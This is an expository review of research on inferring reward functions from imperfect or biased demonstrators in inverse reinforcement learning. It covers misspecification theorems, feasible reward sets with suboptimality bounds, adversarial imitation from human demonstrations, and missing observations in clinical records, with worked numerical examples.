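These results concern a learner that assumes nothing about people, and a fairly modest assumption may be enough to avoid the worst errors. If the learner assumes that the robot does better than chance at getting what it wants, the robot in the two-room flat must like the kitchen. Armstrong and Mindermann also recommend making such assumptions, which they call "normative assumptions" because no observation of behaviour can establish them. They point out that people often agree when they judge someone to be irrational. Somebody who sees a friend lock the keys in the car does not conclude that the friend wanted to be locked out. Since behaviour alone can't show whether the friend made a mistake, people must already share some assumptions about what others want and how they go wrong.

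But a broad assumption excludes only gross errors. In the earlier example, drivers take route A on 70 per cent of trips because most of them have never heard of the shortcut, route B. The assumption that drivers do better than chance holds whether they prefer A or don't know about B. To distinguish these cases, the learner needs an assumption about what drivers know.

Some researchers have added particular biases to their model of the demonstrator by hand. Evans and colleagues (2015) inferred people's preferences together with biases such as myopic planning and hyperbolic discounting, in which a person's preference between two future rewards can reverse as the earlier one approaches. This approach depends on the researcher listing the right biases. Another idea is to treat biases as the result of making the best use of limited computing power, which would give a prior over planners. Armstrong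 and Mindermann think this would be extremely hard in practice, and it would wrongly assume that human goals are roughly those of evolution.

Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the behavioural model from data instead. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, such work assumes that the person's planner is close to noisily rational, and that the learner can study the planner in tasks where it already knows the reward. The first assumption excludes the reversed planner because it is as far from rational as possible. The second lets the learner identify systematic mistakes. If a robot known to want the kitchen keeps walking past a door, the learner can infer that the robot overlooks doors, and allow for this when the robot's goal is unknown.

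This is a sensible way to learn about biases, but it moves the normative assumption into the training tasks. An experimenter who pays people a pound for each correct answer knows their reward only by assuming that they want nothing but the money, when they might also want to finish early. The planner must also stay the same across tasks. A driver who plans well in a small experiment that shows every route on a screen may still miss a shortcut near home because they don't know it exists.

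### How wrong a behavioural model can be

If a learner has to assume a behavioural model, and the model will always be somewhat wrong, it helps to know which errors are harmless. Skalse and Abate worked this out in their 2023 paper. Let $f$ be the behavioural model that the learner assumes and $g$ the rule by which the demonstrator really acts, so that each turns a reward function into a policy. A demonstrator with true reward $R^*$ shows the policy $g(R^*)$. With unlimited data, the learner returns a reward $R_H$ that explains this policy under its own model:

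$$f(R_H) = g(R^*).$$

The model $f$ is robust to misspecification with $g$ if, for every $R^*$, every such $R_H$ is equivalent to $R^*$. The definition also requires that $f$ gives equivalent rewards when it is correct, and that $f$ can produce every policy that $g$ produces.

"Equivalent" can mean that the two rewards have the same optimal policies in the environment or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order. The table shows which demonstrators each model can handle under each definition.

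| Assumed model | Same optimal policies | Same ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | none except an optimal one | none, even if the model is correct |
| Boltzmann-rational | any who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | Boltzmann-rational, with any $\beta$ |
| Maximum causal entropy | any who acts as the model predicts for some reward with the same optimal policies | maximum causal entropy, with any $\alpha$ |

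Under the optimality model, a recording amounts to a list of the best actions in each state. Two rewards have the same optimal policies exactly when they give the same list, so if a demonstrator's mistakes change the list, the learner infers a reward with different optimal policies. Only an optimal demonstrator can avoid this error, and even an optimal one causes it by leaving out an equally good action, because the learner can't distinguish a tie from a preference. A correct list still can't determine the full ranking of policies, because it doesn't rank the remaining actions.

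The Boltzmann-rational model does better because any policy that sometimes takes every action is Boltzmann-rational for some reward. The learner infers that reward, under which the most frequent action in each state is optimal. So the learner still recovers the correct optimal policy from a demonstrator who chooses correctly between two actions only 51 per cent of the time. It also recovers the correct policy from the distracted drivers, who took their preferred route on 66 per cent of trips. It doesn't recover it from the drivers who don't know the shortcut, because their most frequent choice is not the best one.

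A learned reward that produces the correct optimal policy may still produce the wrong one if the environment changes. Suppose a robot prefers the kitchen to the study and the study to the hall, but because of a habit it heads for the kitchen 60 per cent of the time, the hall 30 per cent and the study 10 per cent. A learner that uses the Boltzmann-rational model correctly ranks the kitchen first but ranks the hall above the study. If somebody locks the kitchen, a planner that uses the learned reward will choose the hall, even though the robot prefers the study.

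A wrong $\beta$ doesn't change the ranking of policies because, as in the two-room flat, it changes only the scale of the inferred reward. The same is true of a wrong weight $\alpha$ in the entropy model. Skalse and Abate prove that these are the only errors that always preserve the ranking, so the guarantee doesn't hold if the demonstrator merely takes more care in some rooms than in others.

They place the maximum-causal-entropy model between the other two. It is more fragile than the Boltzmann-rational model because it includes a bonus for keeping options open, which the learner has to subtract when it infers rewards from the demonstrator's choices. Suppose road X is worth 1, and road Y is worth 2 and later forks into ten equally good streets. A Boltzmann-rational driver with $\beta = 1$ ignores the number of streets and takes Y 73 per cent of the time. With $\alpha = 1$, a learner that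 assumes maximum causal entropy attributes $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ of Y's appeal to the ten streets. The driver's choices imply a total advantage of 1 for Y, so the learner concludes that Y is worth 1.30 less than X.

### Small errors about time and the environment

A behavioural model also contains transition probabilities and a discount factor, which researchers often choose somewhat arbitrarily. In 2023, Skalse and Abate proved that if either is wrong, none of the three standard models guarantees the correct optimal policies. They expected a nearly correct value to give a nearly correct reward, but their definition treated two rewards as either equivalent or not, so it couldn't measure how close two rewards were.

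*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) replaced that definition with a STARC metric, which measures the distance between two rewards. The metric removes differences that never affect the ranking of policies, such as potential shaping, then scales both rewards to the same size and takes half the distance between them. The distance is 0 if the two rewards rank policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in the opposite order. Almost all pairs of rewards have a distance close to 0.5, so a learned reward at that distance from the true one is little better than a random guess. A small distance guarantees that a planner loses little by optimising the learned reward instead of the true one.

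By this measure, no standard model can guarantee an error below 0.5 if the discount is wrong by any amount, because of potential shaping. Suppose a commuter can walk to work directly, for a reward of 1, or through a park, for a reward of 0. The commuter's discount factor is 0.90, but the learner assumes 0.91. An altered reward adds 182 for entering the park and subtracts 200 for leaving it one step later. With a discount of 0.91, the 200 counts for 182 and the two changes cancel, so the learner can't distinguish the altered reward from the true one. With the commuter's own discount of 0.90, the 200 counts for only 180. The park route is then worth 2, so a planner that uses the altered reward with this discount will send the commuter through the park.

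With a discount error of 0.001 instead of 0.01, the same construction works with rewards ten times as large. The theorem shows that the data do not rule out a badly wrong reward, but it does not show that an algorithm is likely to return one. A learner that prefers small rewards, for example, is very unlikely to assign +182 and −200 to a walk through a park. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the candidate rewards might avoid the problem, provided that the true reward is still among them. In their abstract, they claim only that mild misspecification "can" lead to very large errors.

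Errors about transitions have a similar effect, which Skalse and Abate illustrate with a slippery grid. The action "right" moves the agent one square to the right on a dry grid, but right, up-right or down-right with equal probability on a slippery one. The other actions slip in the same way. The example uses two reward functions that assign different values to these moves, with the signs reversed for moves to the left and zero reward for moves straight up or down.

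| Reward | Right | Up-right | Down-right | Average on a slippery grid | Value on a dry grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $R_1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $R_2$ | −1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | −1 |

If a learner wrongly assumes that the grid is slippery, it can't distinguish $R_1$ from $R_2$. On the real, dry grid, $R_1$ favours going right and $R_2$ favours going left. The difference lies entirely in diagonal moves that the learner assumes are common but that never happen.

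The 2024 paper also proves that two very similar policies can come from rewards with almost opposite rankings. This holds under any continuous behavioural model, meaning one in which small changes in the reward make only small changes in the policy. In the two-room flat with $\beta = 1$, a robot that values the kitchen at 0.01 more than the hall moves from the hall to the kitchen 50.2 per cent of the time, and one that values it at 0.01 less does so 49.8 per cent of the time. An observer would need about 200,000 choices to tell them apart reliably. If $\beta$ really is 1, confusing the two robots matters little because the rooms' rewards are almost equal. But if the robot is very erratic, with a $\beta$ of 0.01, the same frequencies come from room rewards that differ by 1, and a planner that chooses the wrong room loses 1 unit of reward at every step.

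These theorems cover every possible true reward, so the guarantee can fail because of a single bad case. Other work reviewed in the 2024 paper looks at particular errors. Freedman and colleagues (2020) studied demonstrators who choose from a different set of options than the learner assumes, as drivers do when they don't know a road exists, and found that the consequences can be catastrophic. Viano and colleagues (2021) proposed an algorithm that reduces the harm from wrong transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate recommend developing more methods of this kind, checking learned rewards carefully, and combining demonstrations with other sources of data.

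### A limit on each demonstrator's loss

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume only an upper bound on each demonstrator's suboptimality gap, and nothing about how the demonstrator goes wrong. The learner keeps the feasible reward set, which contains every reward under which each demonstrator stays within their bound. Ng and Russell's original condition is the special case with one demonstrator and a bound of zero.

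Write $d^k$ for the occupancy measure of demonstrator $k$, rescaled to sum to 1, and $\epsilon^k$ for the bound on this demonstrator's gap. Rewards are non-negative and sum to 1 over all state-action pairs, which fixes their scale. A reward $r$ is feasible if some function $v$ on states satisfies

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_s \mu_0(s)\,v(s) - r\cdot d^k \le \epsilon^k \quad \text{for every demonstrator } k,$$

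$$v(s) \ge r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s') \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a,$$

where $\mu_0$ is the distribution over starting states. The second line makes $v$ at least as high as the best return available from each state. The first line then ensures that no policy can beat demonstrator $k$ by more than $\epsilon^k$. All the constraints are linear in $r$ and $v$, so a standard linear programme can search the set.

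For example, a task might have one step and three actions, of which action 1 is best. Ana and Ben both take action 1 with probability 0.7. The rest of the time, Ana takes action 2 and Ben takes action 3. Each has a bound of 0.3. A demonstrator's loss is the highest of the three rewards minus the demonstrator's average reward.

| Reward for actions 1, 2, 3 | Best action | Ana's loss | Ben's loss | Feasible? |
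|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | yes |
| (0.4, 0.6, 0) | 2 | 0.14 | 0.32 | no |
| (0.45, 0.50, 0.05) | 2 | 0.035 | 0.17 | yes |
| (0.05, 0.475, 0.475) | 2 and 3 | 0.2975 | 0.2975 | yes |

If we use only Ana's record, the reward (0.4, 0.6, 0) is possible, and it makes action 2 best. Ben's record rules this reward out, because he never takes action 2 and his loss would exceed his bound. The near-tie (0.45, 0.50, 0.05) also makes action 2 best, but it satisfies both bounds. The reward in the last row is worse, since it makes action 1 nearly worthless. Both demonstrators still stay just within their bounds, because each sometimes takes an action with a high reward in that row.

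A bound on the loss is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann ask for. In this example, it only just excludes the fully reversed preference (0, 0.5, 0.5), under which each demonstrator would lose 0.35.

Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set of feasible rewards. It shrinks the set exactly when the new demonstrator's loss would exceed their bound under at least one reward that was still feasible. Adding Ben's record shrinks the set because he would lose 0.32 under the reward (0.4, 0.6, 0), and his bound is 0.3.

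Kim and colleagues compare their result with that of Poiani and colleagues (2024), who showed that adding suboptimal demonstrators to an optimal one shrinks the feasible set. In the three-action task, an optimal demonstrator shows only that action 1 is at least as good as the others. If a second demonstrator always takes action 2 and has a suboptimality bound of 0.1, the learner also knows that action 2 is at most 0.1 worse than action 1. This would be useful if action 1 later became unavailable. Kim and colleagues want to do without the optimal demonstrator.

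### When imperfect demonstrators are enough

To measure how well the feasible set identifies the right rewards, Kim and colleagues ask how bad the truly optimal policy could look under any reward in the set. If $d^\star$ is the occupancy measure of that policy, the quantity is

$$\mathrm{Gap} = \max_{r \text{ feasible}} \Big[\max_d\, r\cdot d - r\cdot d^\star\Big].$$

The gap is zero when every feasible reward makes the optimal policy optimal. In Ana and Ben's task, it is about 0.43, and the reward in the last row of the table comes close to that. Kim and colleagues prove two upper limits on the gap, both assuming that the bounds do not exclude any of the rewards they hope to recover.

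One limit depends on how close the demonstrators come to acting optimally:

$$\mathrm{Gap} \le \min_{(d,\epsilon)} \big\{\lVert d - d^\star\rVert_1 + \epsilon\big\}.$$

The minimum is taken over the demonstrators and all mixtures of them. The term $\lVert d - d^\star\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute differences in how often the two policies visit each state-action pair. Ana and Ben are each at a distance of 0.6 from the optimal policy and have a bound of 0.3, so the theorem guarantees only that the gap is at most 0.9. The guarantee becomes useful when a demonstrator, or a mixture of demonstrators, acts almost optimally.

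The other limit allows every demonstrator to be far from optimal. Let $\tilde r$ be any reward that makes the optimal policy look worse than the best by more than $\delta$. Suppose that for each such $\tilde r$ there is a demonstrator $k$ and a reward $r'$, one that does make the optimal policy optimal, such that

- demonstrator $k$'s loss under $r'$ is between $\epsilon^k - \delta$ and $\epsilon^k$, and
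- the optimal policy's lead over demonstrator $k$ is larger under $\tilde r$ than under $r'$.

Then the gap is at most $\delta$. The proof splits demonstrator $k$'s loss under $\tilde r$ into three parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathrm{loss}(\tilde r, d^\star)}_{>\,\delta} + \underbrace{(\tilde r - r')\cdot(d^\star - d^k)}_{>\,0} + \underbrace{\mathrm{loss}(r', d^k)}_{\ge\,\epsilon^k-\delta} \;>\; \epsilon^k.$$

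The total exceeds the demonstrator's bound, so $\tilde r$ is not feasible. The demonstrators must therefore make different mistakes, so that each wrong reward fails to explain at least one demonstrator's behaviour. Kim and colleagues also show that a finite number of demonstrators can be enough to exclude all the wrong rewards.

The theorem also needs bounds close to the demonstrators' actual losses. Suppose the true reward in the three-action task is (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), so Ana and Ben each lose 0.075. If the learner knows this figure, the gap falls from 0.43 to about 0.11 with no change in the demonstrations. A looser bound is safe but may give the learner very little information.

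### Where pooled estimates stay wrong

Kim and colleagues also prove that, on data for which their own method does well, two common estimators can remain badly wrong. One is maximum-entropy inference with a separate $\beta$ for each demonstrator, which the researcher sets in advance according to that person's bound. In the proof, a good demonstrator almost always takes the right one of two actions, and many bad demonstrators always take the wrong one. If the good demonstrator is right 95 per cent of the time and has a bound of 0.05, a feasible reward can favour the wrong action by at most 0.053. The bad demonstrators have a bound of 1, so they rule out no rewards. But the maximum-entropy estimate counts each of them as evidence for the wrong action, and enough of them will outweigh the good demonstrator.

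This is a weakness of pooling data, though the example puts the older method at a disadvantage. A bound of 1 means that a person's behaviour may carry no information about the reward, and a careful researcher would give such a person a $\beta$ close to zero. The proof works for any $\beta$ above zero, but it requires more bad demonstrators as $\beta$ shrinks.

The other estimator learns from rankings of demonstrations. In this proof, an optimal demonstrator always takes action 1, two mediocre ones almost always take action 2, and a bad one always takes action 3. The rankings correctly place the optimal demonstrator and both mediocre ones above the bad one. Two of these comparisons favour action 2 and only one favours action 1, so the estimator gives all of the reward to action 2. The feasible set avoids this error because it includes only rewards under which the optimal demonstrator's behaviour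 is optimal.

However, the data omit the most useful comparison, which is that the optimal demonstrator is better than one of the mediocre ones. With that comparison added, the same estimator would give almost nine tenths of the reward to action 1. The proof shows that true comparisons can mislead when important ones are missing, but not that rankings are generally worse than bounds.

### Choosing one reward from the set

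Planning requires a single reward, but the feasible set usually contains many and always includes the useless reward that scores everything equally. Kim and colleagues therefore choose the feasible reward that gives the demonstrators, on average, the largest lead over a baseline policy that the researcher believes is much worse. For Ana and Ben, with random choice as the baseline, this rule selects the correct reward, (1, 0, 0), even though much worse rewards are feasible.

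The rule favours whatever the demonstrators do more often than the baseline, so it can reintroduce the error that the bounds were meant to prevent. Take the shortcut B again, which six drivers in ten have never heard of and the other four use on three trips in four. Let the true reward be 0 for A and 1 for B. The uninformed drivers lose 1 per trip and the informed ones lose 0.25 on average. Suppose the learner is given both figures as bounds. These still allow A's reward to exceed B's by up to 1/3. Because the drivers overall take A on 70 per cent of trips, the rule chooses the reward that favours A by the full 1/3. If the informed drivers always took B and had a bound of zero, the rule would give A and B equal rewards.

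### Portals and arithmetic tools

Kim and colleagues tested their method on a problem much like the shortcut. An agent crosses a grid of 20 by 20 squares that contains 20 portals, each leading from one square to another. A demonstrator who doesn't know a portal walks as if it were not there. In one series of tests, each new demonstrator knows one more portal than the last, so the twentieth is optimal. In the other series, each demonstrator knows only one portal, and no two know the same one. Each demonstrator supplies 100 runs of 40 steps.

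The table shows the truly optimal policy's shortfall under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps. Lower is better.

| Demonstrators | Method | One demonstrator | Twenty demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more portal | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows a different portal | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

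In the last two rows, 19 of the 20 demonstrators walk past any given portal, so the portal looks unattractive in the pooled data, and adding demonstrators hardly helps the maximum-entropy method. The feasible-set method combines what each person knows and comes close to the right answer, even though none of the demonstrators is good.

These results call for caution, though, because a low shortfall doesn't by itself show that an agent trained on the reward would use the portals. A reward that scores everything equally would have a shortfall of zero on this measure. The feasible-set method also received a baseline policy to compare with, which the maximum-entropy method did not. The maximum-entropy method also used $\beta = 1$ for every demonstrator, regardless of how many portals they knew.

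The second experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to score solutions to arithmetic problems. A correct solution calls the right tools in order, such as "add" and then "divide". Each of five artificial demonstrators knew one of the five tools and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. After training, the researchers measured how often the model scored a fully correct solution above one with a single wrong tool name. The feasible-set method did so 63.7 per cent of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2 per cent with all five. Maximum entropy averaged 32.3 per cent, worse than guessing.

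The design of this test favoured the new method. The baseline solution gave every tool name as "unknown", which the demonstrators also wrote when they made a mistake. A rule that rewards whatever the demonstrators do more often than the baseline therefore penalises their mistakes directly. People's mistakes are rarely so easy to recognise. The researchers also measured only the scores and did not use them to train a model to solve the problems.

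### Who could supply the bounds

This approach depends entirely on bounds on how much a person loses under a reward that nobody knows yet. In tasks with a measurable result, a supervisor could estimate this loss from the results. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, an operator who succeeds in 90 out of 100 attempts loses at most about 0.1, allowing for sampling error. But the success signal would then itself be a reward, and the learner could train on it directly. Bounds are most useful where a teacher or examiner can judge how good somebody is without being able to write down what makes them good. Even then, it would be odd to ask a driving instructor whether a driver is at most 0.1 below the best, because that number depends on a scale on which the rewards of all state-action pairs add up to 1.

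Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds may be unknown, and suggest treating them as settings of the algorithm, starting with loose values and tightening them while watching performance on validation data. They used 0.1 for every demonstrator in both experiments. But measuring validation performance requires some other way to recognise good behaviour, and the learner gets no warning when a bound is too tight. If the true reward is (1, 0, 0), Ana and Ben each lose 0.3, so setting their bounds at 0.2 excludes the true reward. The feasible set still doesn't become empty, because the reward that scores everything equally fits any demonstrator under any bound.

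It may be easier for people to say which of two demonstrators did better. If demonstrator $i$ outperforms demonstrator $j$ by at least $\epsilon_{ij}$, the reward must also satisfy the linear constraint $r\cdot(d^i - d^j) \ge \epsilon_{ij}$. When $\epsilon_{ij} > 0$, this constraint excludes the reward that scores everything equally, which no bound on a single demonstrator can do.

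## Demonstrations from people and from imperfect policies

Kim and colleagues wrote their imperfect demonstrators by hand, and the GAIL and AIRL experiments used policies trained on the true reward. Finding out how far such results carry over to people requires running the same methods on both human and synthetic demonstrations. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) did this in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, a study in which they trained more than 500,000 policies.

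### One program with more than fifty settings

They wrote a single adversarial imitation program with over 50 adjustable design choices, such as the reward formula, the discriminator's inputs and how to keep the discriminator from overfitting. They drew combinations of settings at random, trained a policy with each, and scored it on the task's own reward. Five of the ten tasks were MuJoCo locomotion tasks. In the others, a simulated five-fingered hand turned a pen, opened a door or hammered a nail. The door and the hammer each counted as two tasks, one with demonstrations from a trained policy and one with demonstrations from a human operator. For each task, the learner received only every twentieth step of 11 demonstrations.

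Orsini and colleagues judged each value of a setting by the 95th percentile of the scores of all policies trained with it. This is roughly the score an engineer could expect to reach by fixing that value and trying 13 random combinations of the other settings. Several settings had a different best value for human data. In the table, $D$ is the probability that a step came from the demonstrator.

| Setting | Trained demonstrators | Human demonstrators |
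|---|---|---|
| Reward | $\log D - \log(1-D)$, as in AIRL | $-\log(1-D)$, as in GAIL |
| Discriminator input | states and actions on most tasks | states without actions |
| Discriminator size | minor effect unless very small | clearly better when small |
| Best regulariser | spectral normalisation | positive-unlabelled loss |

Spectral normalisation limits how sharply the discriminator's output can change between similar inputs. On the four easiest locomotion tasks, which many earlier papers relied on, the program did very well without a regulariser, so researchers who tested only on those tasks would have had no reason to add one. Regularisation was more important with human demonstrations than with demonstrations from trained policies.

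The final scores show how much more the human tasks depended on good settings. On the scale below, a random policy scores 0 and each task's demonstrator scores 1.

| | Door, trained | Door, human | Hammer, trained | Hammer, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator's raw score | 2,882 | 796 | 12,794 | 3,071 |
| 90th percentile of learners | 0.72 | 0.25 | 1.08 | 0.46 |
| 95th percentile | 0.91 | 0.83 | 1.26 | 1.15 |
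| 99th percentile | 1.04 | 2.29 | 1.37 | 3.04 |
| Best learner | 1.16 | 3.73 | 1.45 | 5.55 |

The best learner from human door demonstrations had a raw score of about 3,100, higher than the trained demonstrator's 2,882. This does not refute the idea that imitation inherits the demonstrator's suboptimality gap, because the best learner was chosen by true reward from over 25,000 combinations tried on each task. An engineer who is imitating because no reward is available could not make that choice. At the 90th percentile, human demonstrations gave much worse learners.

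### What differs besides skill

If the random policy's score is counted as zero, the human demonstrators scored a little over a quarter of what the trained ones did. This gap may not explain the changed rankings, because some of it comes from what the task rewards. The door task gives the most reward when the door is fully open, and a person may have stopped slightly before that, thinking it was open enough. Some of the hammer demonstrations scored so low that Orsini and colleagues suspect they failed outright.

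The human data also differed in ways unrelated to skill. People pause to think, so in some states the most common action is to do nothing and the useful action is rare. Their next action may also depend on more than the current state, which a policy that acts on the current state alone can't copy. People could end an episode whenever they liked, and some demonstrations ran longer than 200 steps, while the learner always had to act for exactly 200. An exact match may therefore have been impossible however well the person performed.

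Orsini and colleagues suspect that this explains the change in the best reward. Under an ideal discriminator, AIRL's reward minimises a divergence that is infinite if the learner visits a state the demonstrator never visits, while the divergence for GAIL's reward is always finite. Suppose a person's demonstrations end when the door opens, but the learner must continue for its remaining steps in states that no demonstration contains. If $D$ is 0.001 there, the learner receives −6.9 per step under AIRL's reward and about 0.001 under GAIL's. The AIRL learner could then raise its total by opening the door later. They have a similar explanation for the discriminator's inputs. A learner that must repeat a movement at a different speed needs different actions, even where its hand passes through the same positions.

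Both explanations concern timing, so the study is weak evidence about near-optimality itself. Demonstrations from a policy saved early in training, when it scored about as well as the person, would have helped to separate the causes. If they had produced the same rankings as the human demonstrations, low skill would be the likely cause. The results do support the paper's practical conclusion that synthetic demonstrations are a poor proxy for human ones, and that an algorithm tuned only on synthetic demonstrations may do badly on human ones. The paper also cautions that two human tasks are too few for general conclusions.

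### Biases added on purpose

In a simulation, a researcher can change one error at a time and still know the true reward. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, started from the Bellman update, the rule by which an optimal planner computes the value of each state:

$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\big(r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big).$$

They then produced biased planners by altering one part of it.

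| Part altered | Resulting bias |
|---|---|
| The maximum over actions | random mistakes (Boltzmann) |
| The transition probabilities | optimism or pessimism; a wrong sense of control over chance |
| The reward | uneven weight on gains and losses |
| The sum of present and future reward | caring mainly about the best single moment |
| The discounting | three forms of short-sightedness |

For the main test, they generated 20 random MDPs with 10 states and 2 actions each, and gave the learner 64 candidate rewards. The learner knew the demonstrator's bias exactly and updated its beliefs on up to 30 recorded steps. Its score was the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it finally gave the true reward. Every bias except the uneven weighting of gains and losses had some strength at which the learner did better than with a perfectly rational demonstrator, and the learner did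 best with a strongly optimistic one. They had expected rational demonstrators to be the most informative.

A simulation of a car merging into traffic shows the reason more clearly. The four candidate rewards weighted speed differently, and the demonstrators differed in how many steps ahead they planned. The third column converts the log loss into a typical probability for the true reward. The last column compares the direction of the true reward weights with that of weights estimated by another method, where 1 is a perfect match.

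| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Probability of the true reward | Similarity of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.50 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.44 | 0.940 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.25 | 0.350 |

With four candidate rewards, 0.25 is the probability the learner assigned to each before seeing any driving. The driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever the reward, so this driver's behavior revealed nothing about it. The short-sighted drivers did the same unless the reward put a large weight on speed, in which case they overtook by going off the road. Their driving was worse, but it was more informative because it varied with the reward.

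The result is less paradoxical than it sounds, because a perfectly rational demonstrator shows only which action is best, as in the two-room flat, and so sets a low standard for informativeness. Chan and colleagues also compared it with each bias at the best of several strengths. More importantly, the learner has to know the bias. When they gave the learner a Boltzmann model instead of the correct one, it inferred the reward so poorly that it could have done better by ignoring the demonstrations. This can happen because log loss penalizes confident mistakes. A learner that spreads its belief evenly over 64 rewards has a loss of 4.16, while one that assigns the true reward a probability of one in a thousand has a loss of 6.91.

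In one of Chan and colleagues' grids, a person who looks only four steps ahead takes a small reward nearby because a larger one is farther away than that. A learner that assumes Boltzmann-rationality infers that the two rewards are about equally good. An approximate model of the person's bias was often enough to avoid this error. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength did better than one that assumed Boltzmann-rationality, and so did a learner that mistook one form of short-sightedness for another. Chan and colleagues are optimistic that modeling people's irrationality is easier than making people rational. That may be so, but in these experiments they gave the learner the type of bias to assume.

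### How far a small modelling error spreads

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how quickly error in the inferred reward grows with error in the assumed model of human behaviour. Their first, discouraging result is that for any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, they can construct a demonstrator who is arbitrarily close to the assumed model but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. This demonstrator is strongly drawn to the exact actions recorded but not to nearby ones, which is hard to imagine in a person.

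Their second answer is a bound. Let $\theta^*$ be the true reward parameters and $\tilde\theta$ the inferred ones, and let $\pi^*$ be the demonstrator's policy and $\tilde\pi$ the assumed one. Then, on average over data sets,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{KL}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\big)\big].$$

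The condition is that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of the reward parameters, curves downwards by at least $c$ everywhere. This fails if raising a parameter makes an action first less likely and then more likely. Hong and colleagues found a three-by-three grid where this happens, but they regard the condition as natural for most behaviour.

The bound keeps the error in the inferred reward small when the assumed model is only slightly wrong, but a model that ignores the drivers who don't know the shortcut is badly wrong. The informed drivers prefer B by 1.10, so a model that assumes everyone knows both routes predicts that 25 per cent of trips take A, when 70 per cent do. The divergence between the actual and predicted choices is about 0.45. Between the true preference and the inferred one, $c$ is about 0.19, so the bound allows an error of up to 2.18. The actual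 error is 1.95. These drivers break the condition, since 60 per cent of them take A whatever B is worth, but with unlimited data the inequality needs only the assumed model to satisfy it.

At first sight this conflicts with Skalse and Abate's proof that any error in the discount factor can leave the reward half wrong. The difference lies in the candidate rewards. Hong and colleagues assume that the data would determine the parameters if the model were correct, which excludes the shaped rewards in Skalse and Abate's construction. For a wrong discount factor they limit the divergence to

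$$\frac{2\,\lvert A\rvert\, R_{max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,\lvert\tilde\gamma-\gamma^*\rvert,$$

where $\lvert A\rvert$ is the number of actions. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discounts of 0.90 and 0.91, this comes to 4.4, about ten times the divergence for the uninformed drivers. The guarantee holds but is very loose.

Experiments by Hong and colleagues suggest that ordinary biases cause smaller reward errors than the guarantee allows. In three small grids, a demonstrator could stop at a safe waypoint worth 1 or risk a longer route past lava to a goal worth 3, and moves went astray 30 per cent of the time. The learner had to infer the goal's value. They varied how much the demonstrator underestimated the risk of going astray, or how much it over-discounted the future. Small divergences always came with small reward errors. The same was true in Lunar Lander, a game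 in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad, when they gave the demonstrator false beliefs about the engines or stopped its training early.

They also collected Lunar Lander games from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a single policy to imitate all ten people and used this clone as the demonstrator. The learner's behavioural model was a blend of the clone and a near-optimal policy, and the error in the inferred reward fell gradually as the clone's share grew. This is encouraging, but each change to the blend brought the model closer to the true demonstrator, and researchers trying to improve a model of people don't know which changes will do that. The learner also had to infer only one number, the position of the landing pad.

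### Sound decisions that look wrong in the record

The demonstrators in all these experiments really do err. In hospital records, a clinician may only appear to err, having acted on something that nobody wrote down. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük et al., 2026) gives an example in which treatment A is best for the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B is best for the rest. The doctors always choose correctly, but the data set omits blood pressure. A maximum-entropy learner would infer that B's reward is higher by $\ln 3$, about 1.10, and that doctors make a mistake one time in four. A planner that maximised this reward would give B to everybody, including the patients who need A.

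Benac and colleagues don't try to recover the missing facts. They ask how much would have to be missing for the decisions to look optimal. Their program first fits an ordinary reward $\bar r$ to the recorded data and freezes it. It then adds a correction for each patient $n$:

$$r_n(x,a) = \bar r(x,a) + \sum_k \kappa(x,\mu_k)\, z_{n,k,a}.$$

Here $x$ is the recorded state. The function $\kappa(x,\mu_k)$ is close to 1 near the point $\mu_k$ and falls to 0 further away, so each number $z_{n,k,a}$ makes action $a$ more or less attractive in one region. The program searches for small corrections that make the recorded actions likely, and the sum of their absolute values measures what is missing.

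They checked this measure by hiding information whose importance they knew. In simulated navigation, the average correction was 1.2 when one hidden fact determined which way the demonstrator turned, 1.1 when one fact determined two turns, and 2.7 when two separate facts determined two turns. They then applied the method to a cancer simulator and to real intensive-care records of treatment for low blood pressure. The table gives the share of actions that the reward model predicted.

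| Data and what the learner could see | No correction | With correction | Size of correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, all but one feature | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Cancer, three features | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
| Cancer, time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care, all recorded features | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care, time and weak predictors | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care, time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

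The last column is the most reliable. The corrections grow as useful information disappears and barely change when the only extra information is uninformative. The gain in accuracy is weaker evidence, because the program chooses each patient's correction using that patient's recorded treatment.

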